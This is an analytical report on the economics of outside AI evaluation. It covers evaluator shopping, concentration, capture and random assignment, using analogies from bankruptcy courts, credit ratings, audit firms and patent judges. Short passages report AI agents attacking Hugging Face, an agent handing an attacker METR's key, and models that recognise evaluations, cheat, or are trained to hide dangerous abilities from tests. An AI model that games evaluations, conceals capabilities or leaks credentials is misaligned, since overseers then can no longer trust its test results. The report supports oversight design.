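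Three of the 375 US bankruptcy judges heard 55 per cent of the large public company bankruptcies filed in 2020, according to Levitin's *Judge Shopping in Chapter 11 Bankruptcy*. He argues that creditors who expect an unfavourable judge settle for less and don't raise even good objections. Their lawyers also have reason to hold back, because they will appear before the same judges again and don't want to anger them. Levitin also found that these three judges gave almost all the approvals of very fast bankruptcy plans that broke clear statutory timelines.

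Houston's bankruptcy court assigned each large case at random to one of only two judges. Bloomberg Tax's *Texas Bankruptcy Court Sticks to Judge Practice Others Banished* (2024) quotes one of them, Marvin Isgur, defending random assignment as a way to stop companies from hand-picking a judge. It did stop companies from choosing between the two, but a company that liked both could still avoid every other judge in the country by filing in Houston.

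The second Houston judge, David Jones, resigned after it emerged that he lived with a bankruptcy lawyer whose firm had business before his court. The firm, Jackson Walker, has agreed to pay $15 million to settle the government's claims over fees he approved, according to Law360's *Jackson Walker, Trustee Agree On $15M Romance Settlement*. No one has shown that companies chose Houston because of this relationship. But so many had chosen it that his undisclosed conflict of interest cast doubt on many of the largest bankruptcies.

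The bankruptcy court in eastern Virginia, which includes Richmond, began assigning large cases randomly among more judges after a higher court criticised its practices. Companies filing there could no longer predict their judge, and the number of major filings fell steeply. The higher court had also limited lawyers' fees in one case, so the change in assignment may not be the whole explanation.

### Credit ratings

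Most developers don't pay the outside evaluators they choose, but Anthropic's payments to Accenture are closer to the usual arrangement in credit rating. Rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and a borrower that issues a bond normally chooses and pays the agencies that rate it.

Investors paid for bond ratings until Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was limited to bonds where S&P had the strongest conflict of interest, such as those likely to bring in higher fees. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, differences between the bonds cannot explain the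 result.

Even honest rating agencies can produce inflated ratings if issuers decide which ratings to publish. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) show this with a mathematical model in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*. Each agency makes an unbiased estimate of a product's quality, with random error. The issuer sees several ratings and publishes the most favourable one.

Suppose a bond deserves a score of 10, and each of three agencies makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. Any one agency's score will average 10, but the highest of the three will average about 10.85. If the bond is so simple that the standard deviation is only 0.1, the highest score will average about 10.08. Issuers therefore gain more from shopping for the highest score when products are complex, because agencies disagree more about them. They also gain more when there are more agencies, because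 the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, consider agencies that may inflate ratings on purpose. An issuer can look at a proposed rating and refuse to buy it, so the agency gets its fee only if the issuer is satisfied. Inflation is risky for the agency, because investors may stop trusting it if the bond fails. A simplified version of the agency's choice is to inflate when:

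$$f > p \times R$$

Here *f* is the fee, *p* is the probability that the inflated rating is exposed and *R* is the future profit the agency would then lose. If the fee is $1 million and the agency has $20 million to lose, it gains by inflating when the chance of exposure is below 5 per cent. In the model, agencies inflate ratings more during booms, when few bonds fail and more investors accept ratings without question.

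Competition can also make matters worse in this model. An issuer that gets a poor rating from the only agency cannot get another, but if there are two agencies, it can buy the better rating.

### Whether competition lowered the quality of ratings

Researchers were able to test these predictions when a third large agency, Fitch, grew. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, compared industries and periods in which Fitch had larger and smaller shares of the market. Where Fitch's share was larger, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings were also less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and predicted defaults less well. The last result matters because higher ratings alone might have meant that the companies were safer.

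*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the evidence. Fitch might have done more business in industries that differed from others in ways that also affected ratings. After controlling for unobserved differences between industries, Bae, Kang and Wang found no relationship between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The case against competition in rating corporate bonds is therefore weaker than Becker and Milbourn's results alone suggest.

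A new rating agency can raise standards. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market*, studied S&P's move into rating insurance companies, a market that A.M. Best had dominated. S&P demanded more than A.M. Best did for a similar rating. The stronger insurers within an A.M. Best grade therefore had a reason to get an S&P rating too, because it set them apart from weaker insurers with the same grade.

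This worked because insurers' customers cared about the difference between the two agencies. A strict AI evaluator could attract developers in the same way if customers, insurers or governments gave more weight to its approval. If they treat every outside evaluation alike, a developer has little to gain from choosing a strict evaluator.

Evidence on complex financial products gives more support to the pessimists. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, examined collateralised debt obligations, bundles of loans and bonds that played a major part in the 2008 financial crisis. Products with top ratings from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than products with a top rating from only one, the opposite of what would be expected if issuers had simply been publishing their best ratings. The agencies also raised their ratings when a competitor used more lenient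 assumptions. Griffin and colleagues call this catering, because the agencies changed their standards to suit the issuers.

Catering by rating agencies leaves less evidence than shopping by issuers. If an agency relaxed its standards to avoid being dropped, an outsider who looked for issuers that had dropped a strict agency would find none.

### The best of three

The advantage of choosing among results is easy to calculate. Suppose each reviewer passes a product 60 per cent of the time, and their decisions are independent. A seller that can try three reviewers and publish the best result fails only if all three reject the product:

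$$1 - (1 - 0.6)^3 = 1 - 0.064 = 0.936$$

The seller passes about 94 per cent of the time, although no reviewer has become more lenient.

Real reviewers all respond to the quality of the product, so their verdicts are not independent in this sense. Suppose that half of all products are safe, and that each reviewer passes 90 per cent of the safe ones and 30 per cent of the unsafe ones. Each reviewer still passes 60 per cent of products overall. The results below assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently.

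| Reviewers the seller can try | Safe products that pass | Unsafe products that pass | Share of passing products that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 34% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 66% | 40% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 83% | 45% |

With three reviewers, 83 per cent of products pass, rather than 94 per cent. The harm comes mostly from unsafe products passing, because nearly all the safe ones would have passed anyway. With enough reviewers to try, almost everything passes, and buyers learn hardly anything from a published pass.

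A seller gains from trying a second reviewer only if reviewers sometimes disagree, so the gain should be greatest where the evidence is hardest to interpret. It also depends on keeping failures private. A buyer who knew that a product had passed one review and failed two could correct for the seller's choice, since that record is much worse than a pass from a single attempt.

### More AI evaluators with the same freedom to choose

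Many people propose training and funding more AI evaluators to address the shortage. This would weaken review if developers kept control over whom they invite and which findings become public, but not otherwise. In the table, which assumes developers have that control, an increase from two evaluators to five raises an unsafe model's chance of getting at least one pass from 51 to 83 per cent, even if the new evaluators are as competent and honest as the old ones.

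AI developers have slightly less freedom than the seller in the example. An evaluation rarely ends in a simple pass, and a developer that wanted to try several evaluators before a launch would have to give each one access to an unreleased model. Some evaluators can also publish without the developer's permission, although the developer can still stop inviting them.

A developer could find a favourable evaluator without years of data. Patent owners chose Albright by reading his standing orders and listening to his speeches, not by studying statistics. A developer can learn just as much from an evaluator's published methods. Before inviting an evaluator, it can find out how the evaluator counts a model's refusals, which made a large difference to one of GPT-6 Astra's biology scores.

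Some patent owners sued only because they could have Albright hear the case. Similarly, a developer might launch a model that it would have delayed if it had expected a stricter evaluator. An easy evaluator could therefore increase the number of risky models on the market, as well as take existing reviews from its competitors.

Evaluators that take no fees could still be tempted to attract developers. Federal judges have fixed salaries and jobs for life, so more cases mean more work for the same pay. Gugliuzza and Anderson suggest that some judges compete anyway because they enjoy the subject, want prestige, hope to help local businesses or want to improve their later career prospects. Albright joined the law firm A&O Shearman in September 2026, as World IP Review's *‘Busiest’ US district patent judge swaps bench for private practice* reported, though that does not show why he sought patent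 cases. An unpaid AI evaluator might similarly want influence over a developer or up-to-date experience for its staff, both of which depend on the developer inviting it.

Not knowing who the reviewer will be can lead the reviewed party to behave better. The Brennan Center argues that plaintiffs who do not know which judge they will get have reason to moderate their claims so that a range of judges might accept them. Similarly, a developer that did not know its evaluator in advance would have to prepare evidence that could satisfy a strict one.

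It is difficult to tell from public documents whether AI developers already shop for evaluators. A system card names the organisations whose results it reports, but does not normally list those the developer rejected or explain why an evaluator that tested one model did not test the next. METR, for example, lists an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol but none of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI seems unlikely to have dropped METR over an unwelcome finding, since it chose METR as an embedded evaluator two months after Astra's release. Anthropic also gave METR deeper access after METR criticised its risk report.

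Anthropic's commercial ties to Accenture make its choice of reviewer more open to suspicion, but they are not evidence that Anthropic expected a lenient review.

Developers have selected among results in a less dangerous setting, Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The highest of 27 scores will usually be partly luck. Choosing the most favourable of several evaluators would have a similar effect, although in this case the developers varied the model and the evaluator stayed the same.

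Bolton and colleagues' model suggests two partial remedies. Issuers could pay agencies before learning the rating, and agencies could be required to disclose every rating they produced. For AI, the second remedy would require a developer to register each outside evaluation before it began and explain why any result was left out. A reader could then see, for example, that a favourable result came from only one of three evaluations. Registration would do less to stop a developer from avoiding strict evaluators from the start, because there would be no evaluation to register.

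## What changes when one evaluator reviews most models

If one evaluator reviews every model for a given type of risk, developers cannot choose a more lenient one. A dominant evaluator also gains experience, compares competing developers by the same standard, and may be able to demand better access to their models. Fewer organisations hold developers' secrets. But the evaluator's mistakes affect every model it reviews, and developers may have no alternative if it stops operating.

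### The gains from concentration

Evaluators learn from repetition, and they need steady funding to keep what they learn. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines evaluation in Africa, argues that project grants can pay for good individual evaluations but not for a lasting ability to follow models through updates and build expertise. That ability requires a permanent team with its own computing power and a multi-year mandate. Spreading the same money over many short projects would let more organisations gain some experience, but might leave none of them with enough experience.

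A single evaluator also makes results easier to compare, as with AISI's cyber tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Company audits show a similar effect. *Auditor Style and Financial Statement Comparability* (Francis, Pinnuck and Watanabe, 2014) found that two companies in the same industry reported more comparable earnings if they shared a large auditor than if they had different ones. Each audit firm has its own way of applying accounting rules, so its clients' accounts resemble each other. This helps investors compare companies, but the auditor's interpretation of the rules may still be wrong.

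With fewer evaluators, fewer people handle sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes software that lets its researchers see records only from models they have permission to study. These restrictions make it safer for one organisation to work with several competing companies, but they also reduce the benefit, because researchers may be unable to use what they learn inside one company at another.

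The last gain is bargaining power. Most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. If several evaluators are interchangeable, a developer can offer poor terms and work with whichever one accepts, whereas a sole credible evaluator can hold out for better terms. METR's history with Anthropic fits this account, since the two worked together on several reviews over a year before Anthropic gave METR's team access similar to an employee's. But by then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly promised deeper access, so METR's prominence may have had little effect on Anthropic's decision.

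Even a dominant evaluator has little bargaining power while outside review is voluntary, and a legal requirement for such review would change this more than any increase in the evaluator's size. Separate evaluators can also bargain together. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter on minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. If all credible evaluators refused to work on worse terms, a developer could not avoid those conditions by choosing a different evaluator.

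### Specialist judges

One test of whether experience helps reviewers make fewer mistakes comes from US patent courts. In 2011 Congress set up the Patent Pilot Program to run for ten years in selected district courts. Judges could volunteer to take patent cases, and colleagues who were randomly assigned such cases could hand them over. *Specialized Trial Courts in Patent Litigation* (Semet, 2019) examined appeals from the first five years and found little evidence that the programme had reduced the rate at which higher courts reversed decisions.

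Schwartz (2008) had reached a similar result in *Practice Makes Perfect?*, a study of claim construction, the stage where a judge decides what a patent covers. Judges who had done it more often did not have fewer of their interpretations reversed.

Reversal rates are an imperfect measure of judges' skill. Most cases are never appealed, and those that are tend to be difficult. The appeal court may also be wrong. Still, if experience had made judges much more accurate, these studies would probably show some sign of it.

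Lemley, Li and Urban (2014), in *Does Familiarity Breed Contempt Among Judges Deciding Patent Cases?*, found that judges with more patent experience were less likely to rule for the patent owner and more likely to find that the accused company had not infringed. Experienced judges may be better at recognising weak claims, or they may have grown impatient with patent owners.

The Federal Circuit is an example of much greater concentration. Congress created this appeal court in 1982 and gave it nearly all US patent appeals. Regional appeal courts had previously treated patents differently, and litigants had competed to get their cases into regions whose courts were more favourable to their side. Moving the appeals to a single court ended that competition at the appeal level.

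It also meant that one court's leniency applied nationwide. *The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's Impact on Patent Litigation* (Henry and Turner, 2006) found that judges became much less likely to hold patents invalid after the new court was created. In 2007 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the Federal Circuit's rigid approach to deciding whether an invention was too obvious to patent. The Federal Circuit had favoured this approach for about two decades, during which no other appeal court heard enough patent cases to develop an alternative.

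*Rethinking Patent Law's Uniformity Principle* (Nard and Duffy, 2007) proposes that at least one more appeals court besides the Federal Circuit should hear patent cases. The argument is stronger for AI evaluation, because the Supreme Court could eventually correct the Federal Circuit, whereas no higher body reviews AI evaluators' findings.

### Industry-specialist auditors

Large audit firms often specialise in particular industries, and early research suggested that their clients benefited. In *Auditor Industry Specialization and Earnings Quality*, Balsam, Krishnan and Yang (2003) found that clients of specialist auditors had smaller discretionary accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that depends on its managers' estimates. Large discretionary accruals can be a sign that managers are manipulating the figures.

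In *Does Auditor Industry Specialization Improve Audit Quality?*, Minutti-Meza (2013) questioned whether industry specialists do better audits. Specialists tend to have different clients from other auditors, including larger companies. When he compared specialists' clients with similar companies that used other auditors, the difference in audit quality disappeared. He also studied companies that had to change auditors when the firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, and again found no benefit from having a specialist.

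*Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?* (Francis, Michas and Seavey, 2013) compared audit markets in 42 countries. Clients of the four largest audit firms reported higher-quality earnings in countries where those firms together did more of the auditing, but lower-quality earnings where one or two of the four dominated the others. Other differences between countries could affect this result, but it suggests that a few strong reviewers of similar size may do better than many weak ones or one dominant one.

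The benefits of specialisation therefore look smaller in careful comparisons than in simple ones. The Delaware bankruptcy judges are an exception, since their skill seems to have saved businesses and jobs. AI evaluators probably have more to gain from experience than auditors do, because auditors already have professional training and standards to follow, while a new AI evaluator may have to invent its tests. But much of that gain should come from the first few reviews. Reviewing its first ten models seems likely to help an evaluator more than going from 50 to 60, and several evaluators could each review ten.

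### Twenty models with a hidden flaw

Suppose 20 models each have a hidden flaw, and any review method has a 10 per cent chance of missing it. If one evaluator reviews all 20 with a method that either works on every model or fails on every model, there is a 10 per cent chance that it misses all 20 flaws and a 90 per cent chance that it misses none.

Now suppose 20 evaluators each review one model and make mistakes independently. The expected number of missed flaws is still two, because 20 × 0.1 = 2. But the chance of missing at least one is far higher:

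$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

The table adds an intermediate case, in which four independent evaluators review five models each.

| Outcome | One evaluator | Four evaluators | Twenty evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number missed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| At least 1 missed | 10% | 34% | 88% |
| At least 5 missed | 10% | 34% | 4% |
| At least 10 missed | 10% | 5% | Under 0.001% |
| All 20 missed | 10% | 0.01% | Practically zero |

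Concentrating evaluation is worse if the main danger is many misses at once, and better if a single miss is enough to cause a disaster. In an intermediate case, where it would take five misses to cause a disaster, four evaluators are the worst of the three arrangements.

If an evaluator misses a flaw that lets one model help with biological weapons, missing it in a second model adds less danger, because an attacker needs only one such model. For loss of control, further flawed models may add more danger than the first. If one developer's agents misbehave, people can switch to other models and use them to investigate and repair the damage, but they could not rely on this if every available model had the same flaw.

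The extra skill needed to make up for the risk of shared failure depends on how harm grows with the number of misses. Suppose it grows with the square, so that two misses are four times as bad as one. The expected harm is then 0.1 × 20² = 40 units with one evaluator and 5.8 with twenty independent ones. The single evaluator would have to cut its chance of failure from 10 per cent to about 1.5 per cent to do as well. If one miss does as much harm as twenty, each of the twenty evaluators would instead need a miss rate of about 0.5 per cent to bring the chance of any miss down to 10 per cent.

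One evaluator would rarely miss everything, because a test that fails on one model may work on another. Twenty organisations would not make independent mistakes if many of them used the same tests. SecureBio, for example, has had a role in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology testing.

A shared mistake is also easier to repair once someone notices it. In the example, finding one missed flaw would prove that the single evaluator had missed the other 19 too, and developers could recall or restrict all the models at once. With 20 independent evaluators, developers would learn nothing about the other models from the same discovery. But someone has to notice the first miss, and a second evaluator with a different method would be most likely to do so.

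### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that relying on one method can make decisions worse even when that method is the most accurate available. The paper studies employers who either all rank job applicants with the same algorithm or each use their own judgement.

In a hypothetical example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is excellent. The firms choose in random order. Each firm's own interviewer ranks the excellent applicant first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 20 per cent. An algorithm does better, ranking that applicant first 65 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 15 per cent.

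If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the excellent applicant whenever the algorithm ranks that person first or second, which is 85 per cent of the time. If both use their own interviewers, the first firm succeeds 60 per cent of the time. When it fails, the second firm's interviewer has to choose between the excellent applicant and one other, and gets this right 70 per cent of the time:

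$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.88$$

The two firms do better overall when both use the less accurate interviewers. But each firm improves its own chances by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both end up using it.

AI developers do not compete to hire the same model, so the result does not carry over directly, but two parts of it are still relevant. A second evaluation by a different, slightly worse method can be more useful than another by the best method. Developers could also create a monoculture unintentionally if each sensibly chose the evaluator with the best record.

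*Picking on the Same Person?* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that machine-learning systems trained on the same data were more likely to fail the same people. Similarly, evaluators who use the same question sets may miss the same dangers, even if they have separate staff and offices.

### Shared networks and ideas

Evaluators could also make the same mistakes because they learned from the same people. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended.

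Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* described a related problem from an earlier stage of the field, when the same donors often funded both evaluators and the policy groups that campaigned for laws requiring evaluations. Leicht also thought evaluators had a reason to look for dramatic abilities, because news of a frightening skill attracts attention and can help the developer look advanced. More careful findings about how likely a model is to misbehave are harder to explain to the public.

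These pressures could make evaluators exaggerate some risks and neglect others, without necessarily making them lenient. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change much of what employers did. Geography could cause similar gaps. Most standing evaluation capacity is in a few rich countries, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes, so evaluators may know little about how people use AI in Africa.

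AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post by someone at the campaign group ControlAI, urged critics to point to specific bad decisions instead of inferring misconduct from people's associations.

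That is a good answer to an accusation of favouritism, but honest experts with the same training can still overlook the same things. AISI found behaviour in GPT-6 Astra that Apollo's tests did not bring out, which is some evidence that today's evaluators look in different places. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators from outside the usual network would also help, although they might need time to learn how frontier models work.

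### Tuning a model to a known test

Developers learn what a dominant evaluator tests for, and can then improve a model's results on those tests without making it safer in general. They can do this without intending to cheat. If an evaluator reports a jailbreak, the developer will block it, but closely related ones may still work.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues tested how much a model gains from training on data from Chatbot Arena. They trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on a test similar to the Arena from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but did not improve its score on a separate test of general knowledge.

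A developer could also gain a visible lead just by testing many versions and choosing the one that scores highest. Dave and colleagues cite the same study's estimate that testing 20 versions raises the expected best score by about 50 points. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 50-point lead should win about 57 per cent of votes against its rival.

Unlike on the Arena, developers usually want a low score on safety tests for dangerous abilities. A developer could lower the score by training the model to refuse the kinds of question an evaluator asks, without removing the underlying knowledge. Axios quotes Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, on models that cheat more and learn to recognise evaluations. A model that had seen many descriptions of one evaluator's methods might recognise that evaluator's tests especially easily.

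The credit rating market, which a few agencies dominate, illustrates the risk of relying on few evaluators. *The Alchemy of CDO Credit Ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) examines securities that banks built from bundles of corporate loans. The average loan was rated only B+, well below investment grade, but most of the securities by value were rated AAA, the top rating. Bundling can legitimately make some securities safer than the loans behind them. But issuers had access to the rating agency's software and used very similar structures for different bundles, which suggests that they designed the securities to fit the agency's model. An error in that model would therefore have affected the ratings of all of them.

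A dominant evaluator can make its tests harder to prepare for by keeping the questions private and replacing them often, and it may have more money to do this than a small evaluator. But developers also have the most reason to study its methods, and each review gives them another chance to learn them. Several evaluators with different private tests would be harder to prepare for, because training a model to pass all of them would come closer to making it safe.

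### Capture through repeated dealing

Capture occurs when a reviewer comes to serve the interests of the party it reviews. This can happen without a bribe if the reviewer wants future work, is friendly with that party or hopes for a job there. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI evaluation is exposed to capture because it depends on the goodwill of a few companies. Chan told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side".

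DeAngelo (1981) argued in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* that a large auditor has more to lose from a dishonest report, because its other clients may hear about it. A large auditor also depends less on any one client. An evaluator that works equally with five developers would lose a fifth of its work if it offended one and was dropped, while an evaluator with a single developer would lose all of it.

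AI has very few frontier developers, so losing OpenAI or Anthropic as a client would matter far more to even the most successful evaluator than losing one of thousands of clients matters to a large audit firm. Developers also have more reason to win over an evaluator whose opinion counts everywhere, and if they succeed, the whole field loses its independent evaluation at once.

Evidence on job moves is mixed. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts rated their future employers more favourably than other agencies did. However, *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts. The prospect of a better job may therefore encourage analysts to do good work in general, but distort their judgement of a prospective employer.

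The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to prevent such conflicts with AEF-1, its minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's check on employment does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. He adds that AEF-1 allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies and cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage.

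He illustrates the problem with an invented evaluator who reviews a company where he used to work and his sister still does. During the review, she offers him a job there at four times his salary. The evaluator also worries that the company won't invite him back if his report is critical. The story combines more conflicts of interest than any real case he describes, but it shows gaps that the Forum could fix. A rule could require staff to disclose job offers and step aside from reviews of a prospective employer. The worry about future access is harder to fix, because no rule for evaluators can make a developer invite them back.

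Dave and colleagues simulated how a captured evaluator would affect the market for AI models. In runs where simple rules controlled the companies, the market became slightly more concentrated, though this could easily have been chance. In two runs where language models made the decisions, the market became slightly less concentrated, while the gap between models' scores and users' satisfaction widened. With so few runs and contradictory results, the simulation is weak evidence of how real developers would behave.

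METR has worked with Anthropic repeatedly and still criticised its risk reports in public, so repeated dealing need not prevent criticism. But outsiders cannot see criticism that an evaluator decided not to make. If several evaluators examined the same report, a gap in one review would be easier to spot.

### When the main evaluator cannot work

A dominant evaluator is also a single point of failure. If it is too busy, loses access to models or has a security breach, developers may have no equally good substitute.

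METR's account of its two security incidents in 2026 describes how an attacker gained access to one of its keys. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal server. The server's AI-written application had a flaw that silently switched off the login check. An attacker asked one of the agents for the key METR used to run public models, and the agent supplied it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of computing credits.

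METR failed to notice partly because its normal work already used so many credits. The developer had provided them for free, so METR received no bill that would have alerted it and could not set a spending limit on the key. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, which kept the damage small.

The second incident was potentially more serious. In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database through a tool for viewing test records. The database was supposed to hold only non-sensitive results, but METR had mistakenly put some sensitive model data in it. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the same tool, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw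 or obtained private data.

METR sensibly shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its own staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out what had happened. But if several developers had needed METR's approval to launch models that week, they would have had to wait or launch without it.

Using one evaluator instead of several involves the same trade-off for secrets as for hidden flaws. Suppose five developers share one evaluator with a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach each year. If each developer had its own evaluator with the same risk, the chance of at least one breach would rise to about 10 per cent, but each breach would expose only one developer instead of all five. The expected number of developers exposed would be the same. In practice, an evaluator holding all five companies' secrets would attract more determined attackers, though it could also afford better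 security. METR hired a security lead and began expanding its security staff after the two incidents.

Delays can do harm even when nobody attacks the evaluator. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI could not properly test the final version of the model's cyber safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said that outside testers it had arranged confirmed the safeguards blocked all known serious jailbreaks. Without AISI's check, the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement.

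Mandatory reviews would increase the evaluator's workload. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers to be assessed by an IVO every six months. An IVO responsible for five developers would have to complete ten assessments a year, and a two-month delay on one would probably delay the others.

When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, more than a thousand listed companies had to find another auditor. They managed it because four other large firms had trained staff and followed the same accounting and auditing standards. If AI had one main evaluator and it collapsed, no other organisation would be ready to take over unless someone had already paid for a second one and given it enough real reviews to stay competent.

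## Assigning evaluators at random

When a field has several competent evaluators, someone must decide which of them reviews each model. Random assignment would take that decision away from developers and give every evaluator enough real reviews to stay in practice. The best-studied switch from choice to random assignment happened at the federal court in Waco, Texas, where patent owners could choose to have Judge Albright hear their cases until July 2022, when the court began assigning patent cases at random.

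### Waco after July 2022

On 25 July 2022 Orlando Garcia, then chief judge of the Western District of Texas, ordered the court to distribute Waco's patent cases at random among the district's twelve judges. Ganglmair, Helmers and Love used the order to measure how much patent owners had valued their choice of judge (*Do Judicial Assignments Matter?*, 2024; published in 2026 as *Randomly Albright*).

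They compared monthly patent filings in the Western District with filings in other districts, before and after the order. Helmers and Love had used the same difference-in-differences method to study Albright's arrival. The chance that a new case would go to Albright fell from 100 per cent to about 11 per cent. New filings fell by about 54 a month relative to the other courts, from 76 to 22, a drop of 71 per cent.

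As a check, they built an artificial comparison court from the ten next most popular patent districts, weighted to resemble the Western District before the order. Filings in the comparison court stayed roughly level after the order, which implies a drop of about 68 per cent in the Western District. The estimated fall is 54 cases a month, or 48 without the cases of one patent owner that filed an unusual number of suits in June 2022, just before the order.

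A simplified version of their model explains why a lottery has this effect. A patent owner files in Waco if:

$$\rho \times B > C$$

Here *ρ* is the chance of getting the preferred judge, *B* is how much more that judge is worth to the patent owner than another judge, and *C* is the cost of filing in Waco instead of in the best alternative court. Suppose *B* is $100,000 and *C* is $20,000. A patent owner who is certain to get Albright gains $80,000 by filing in Waco. With an 11 per cent chance of getting him, the expected benefit is only $11,000, which is less than the cost, so the patent owner files elsewhere or not at all. The judges can still differ as much as before, but the lottery makes getting the preferred one too unlikely to justify the cost of filing in Waco.

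In the cases assigned by lot, Ganglmair and colleagues found that Albright set trial dates about 212 days earlier than the other judges, though only 27 cases had a trial date. They have only weak evidence that defendants before Albright were less likely to challenge a patent as claiming unpatentable subject matter. Defendants did so in none of his 34 cases and in about 4 of the other judges' 164. If his defendants had been as likely as the others to bring such a challenge, there would still have been a 43 per cent chance of none in 34 cases.

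### The exception for related cases

The order had a large exception for related cases. If a patent owner had already sued over the same patent, the court usually sent the new case to the judge who had the earlier one, so that a second judge would not have to learn the same material. Albright had already received so many patent cases that many new lawsuits were related to one of his.

Ganglmair and colleagues excluded these related cases from their count of filings after the order, because the court did not assign them by lot. But their figure of 76 filings a month before the order appears to include them. The law firm Goodwin counted 540 Waco patent cases of all kinds from August 2021 to February 2022, or 77 a month. Ganglmair and colleagues therefore seem to have calculated the 71 per cent drop by comparing all the earlier filings with only the unrelated later ones, which exaggerates the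 fall in total filings. Goodwin counted 403 cases in the same seven months a year later, a fall of 25 per cent.

Albright received 199 of those 403 cases. His share was between 36 and 65 per cent every month, whereas an even draw among twelve judges would have given him about 8 per cent. In October 2022 Cedar Lane Technologies filed 18 lawsuits, which all went to him because he already had its related cases. Goodwin noted that related cases did not fully explain Albright's share, so outsiders could not tell exactly how the court was assigning cases.

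His share fell to 14 per cent in March 2023, but the exception still mattered. He received 189 patent cases in 2023, or 43 per cent of Waco's total, according to Patent Progress' *New Case-Assignment Order Marks Next Step in Curbing Judge Shopping in Texas* (2024). Patent Progress is linked to the technology trade group that helped fund the Waco research. *Judge Albright Still Sees Most of Waco's Patent Cases*, by RPX, a company that tracks patent litigation, gives a similar figure of 48 per cent for the second quarter of 2024.

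On 30 May 2024 Garcia's successor, Alia Moses, narrowed the exception. Under the new order from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2024), a party that wants to bring related patent cases together must give legal and factual reasons to the judge who would give up the case. A patent owner who wants Albright must therefore persuade another judge, who may readily agree. RPX's *Judge Cardone Takes West Texas Case Assignment Matter into Her Own Hands* (2024) describes a lawsuit against LG Electronics that the lottery assigned to Kathleen Cardone. She passed it to Albright within days because he had handled six earlier lawsuits in the same campaign.

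Even so, Albright received few new cases that summer, according to RPX's *Judge Albright's Caseload Remained Slim in Q3 Due to Waco Assignment Order*. The stricter rule also had a drawback. When an inventor sued Apple and Google in Waco that June, one case went to Albright and the other to a different judge, so two judges may have had to do much of the same preparation.

### The Judicial Conference's policy

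Concern about Waco led to a national policy, though it did not apply to most patent cases. In November 2021 two senators complained to Chief Justice John Roberts about the concentration of patent lawsuits, and he called for a study. The study committee concluded that bankruptcy and other civil cases could have the same problem. Meanwhile, opponents of federal policies on issues such as immigration and abortion were filing lawsuits in small Texas divisions where the only judge was sympathetic.

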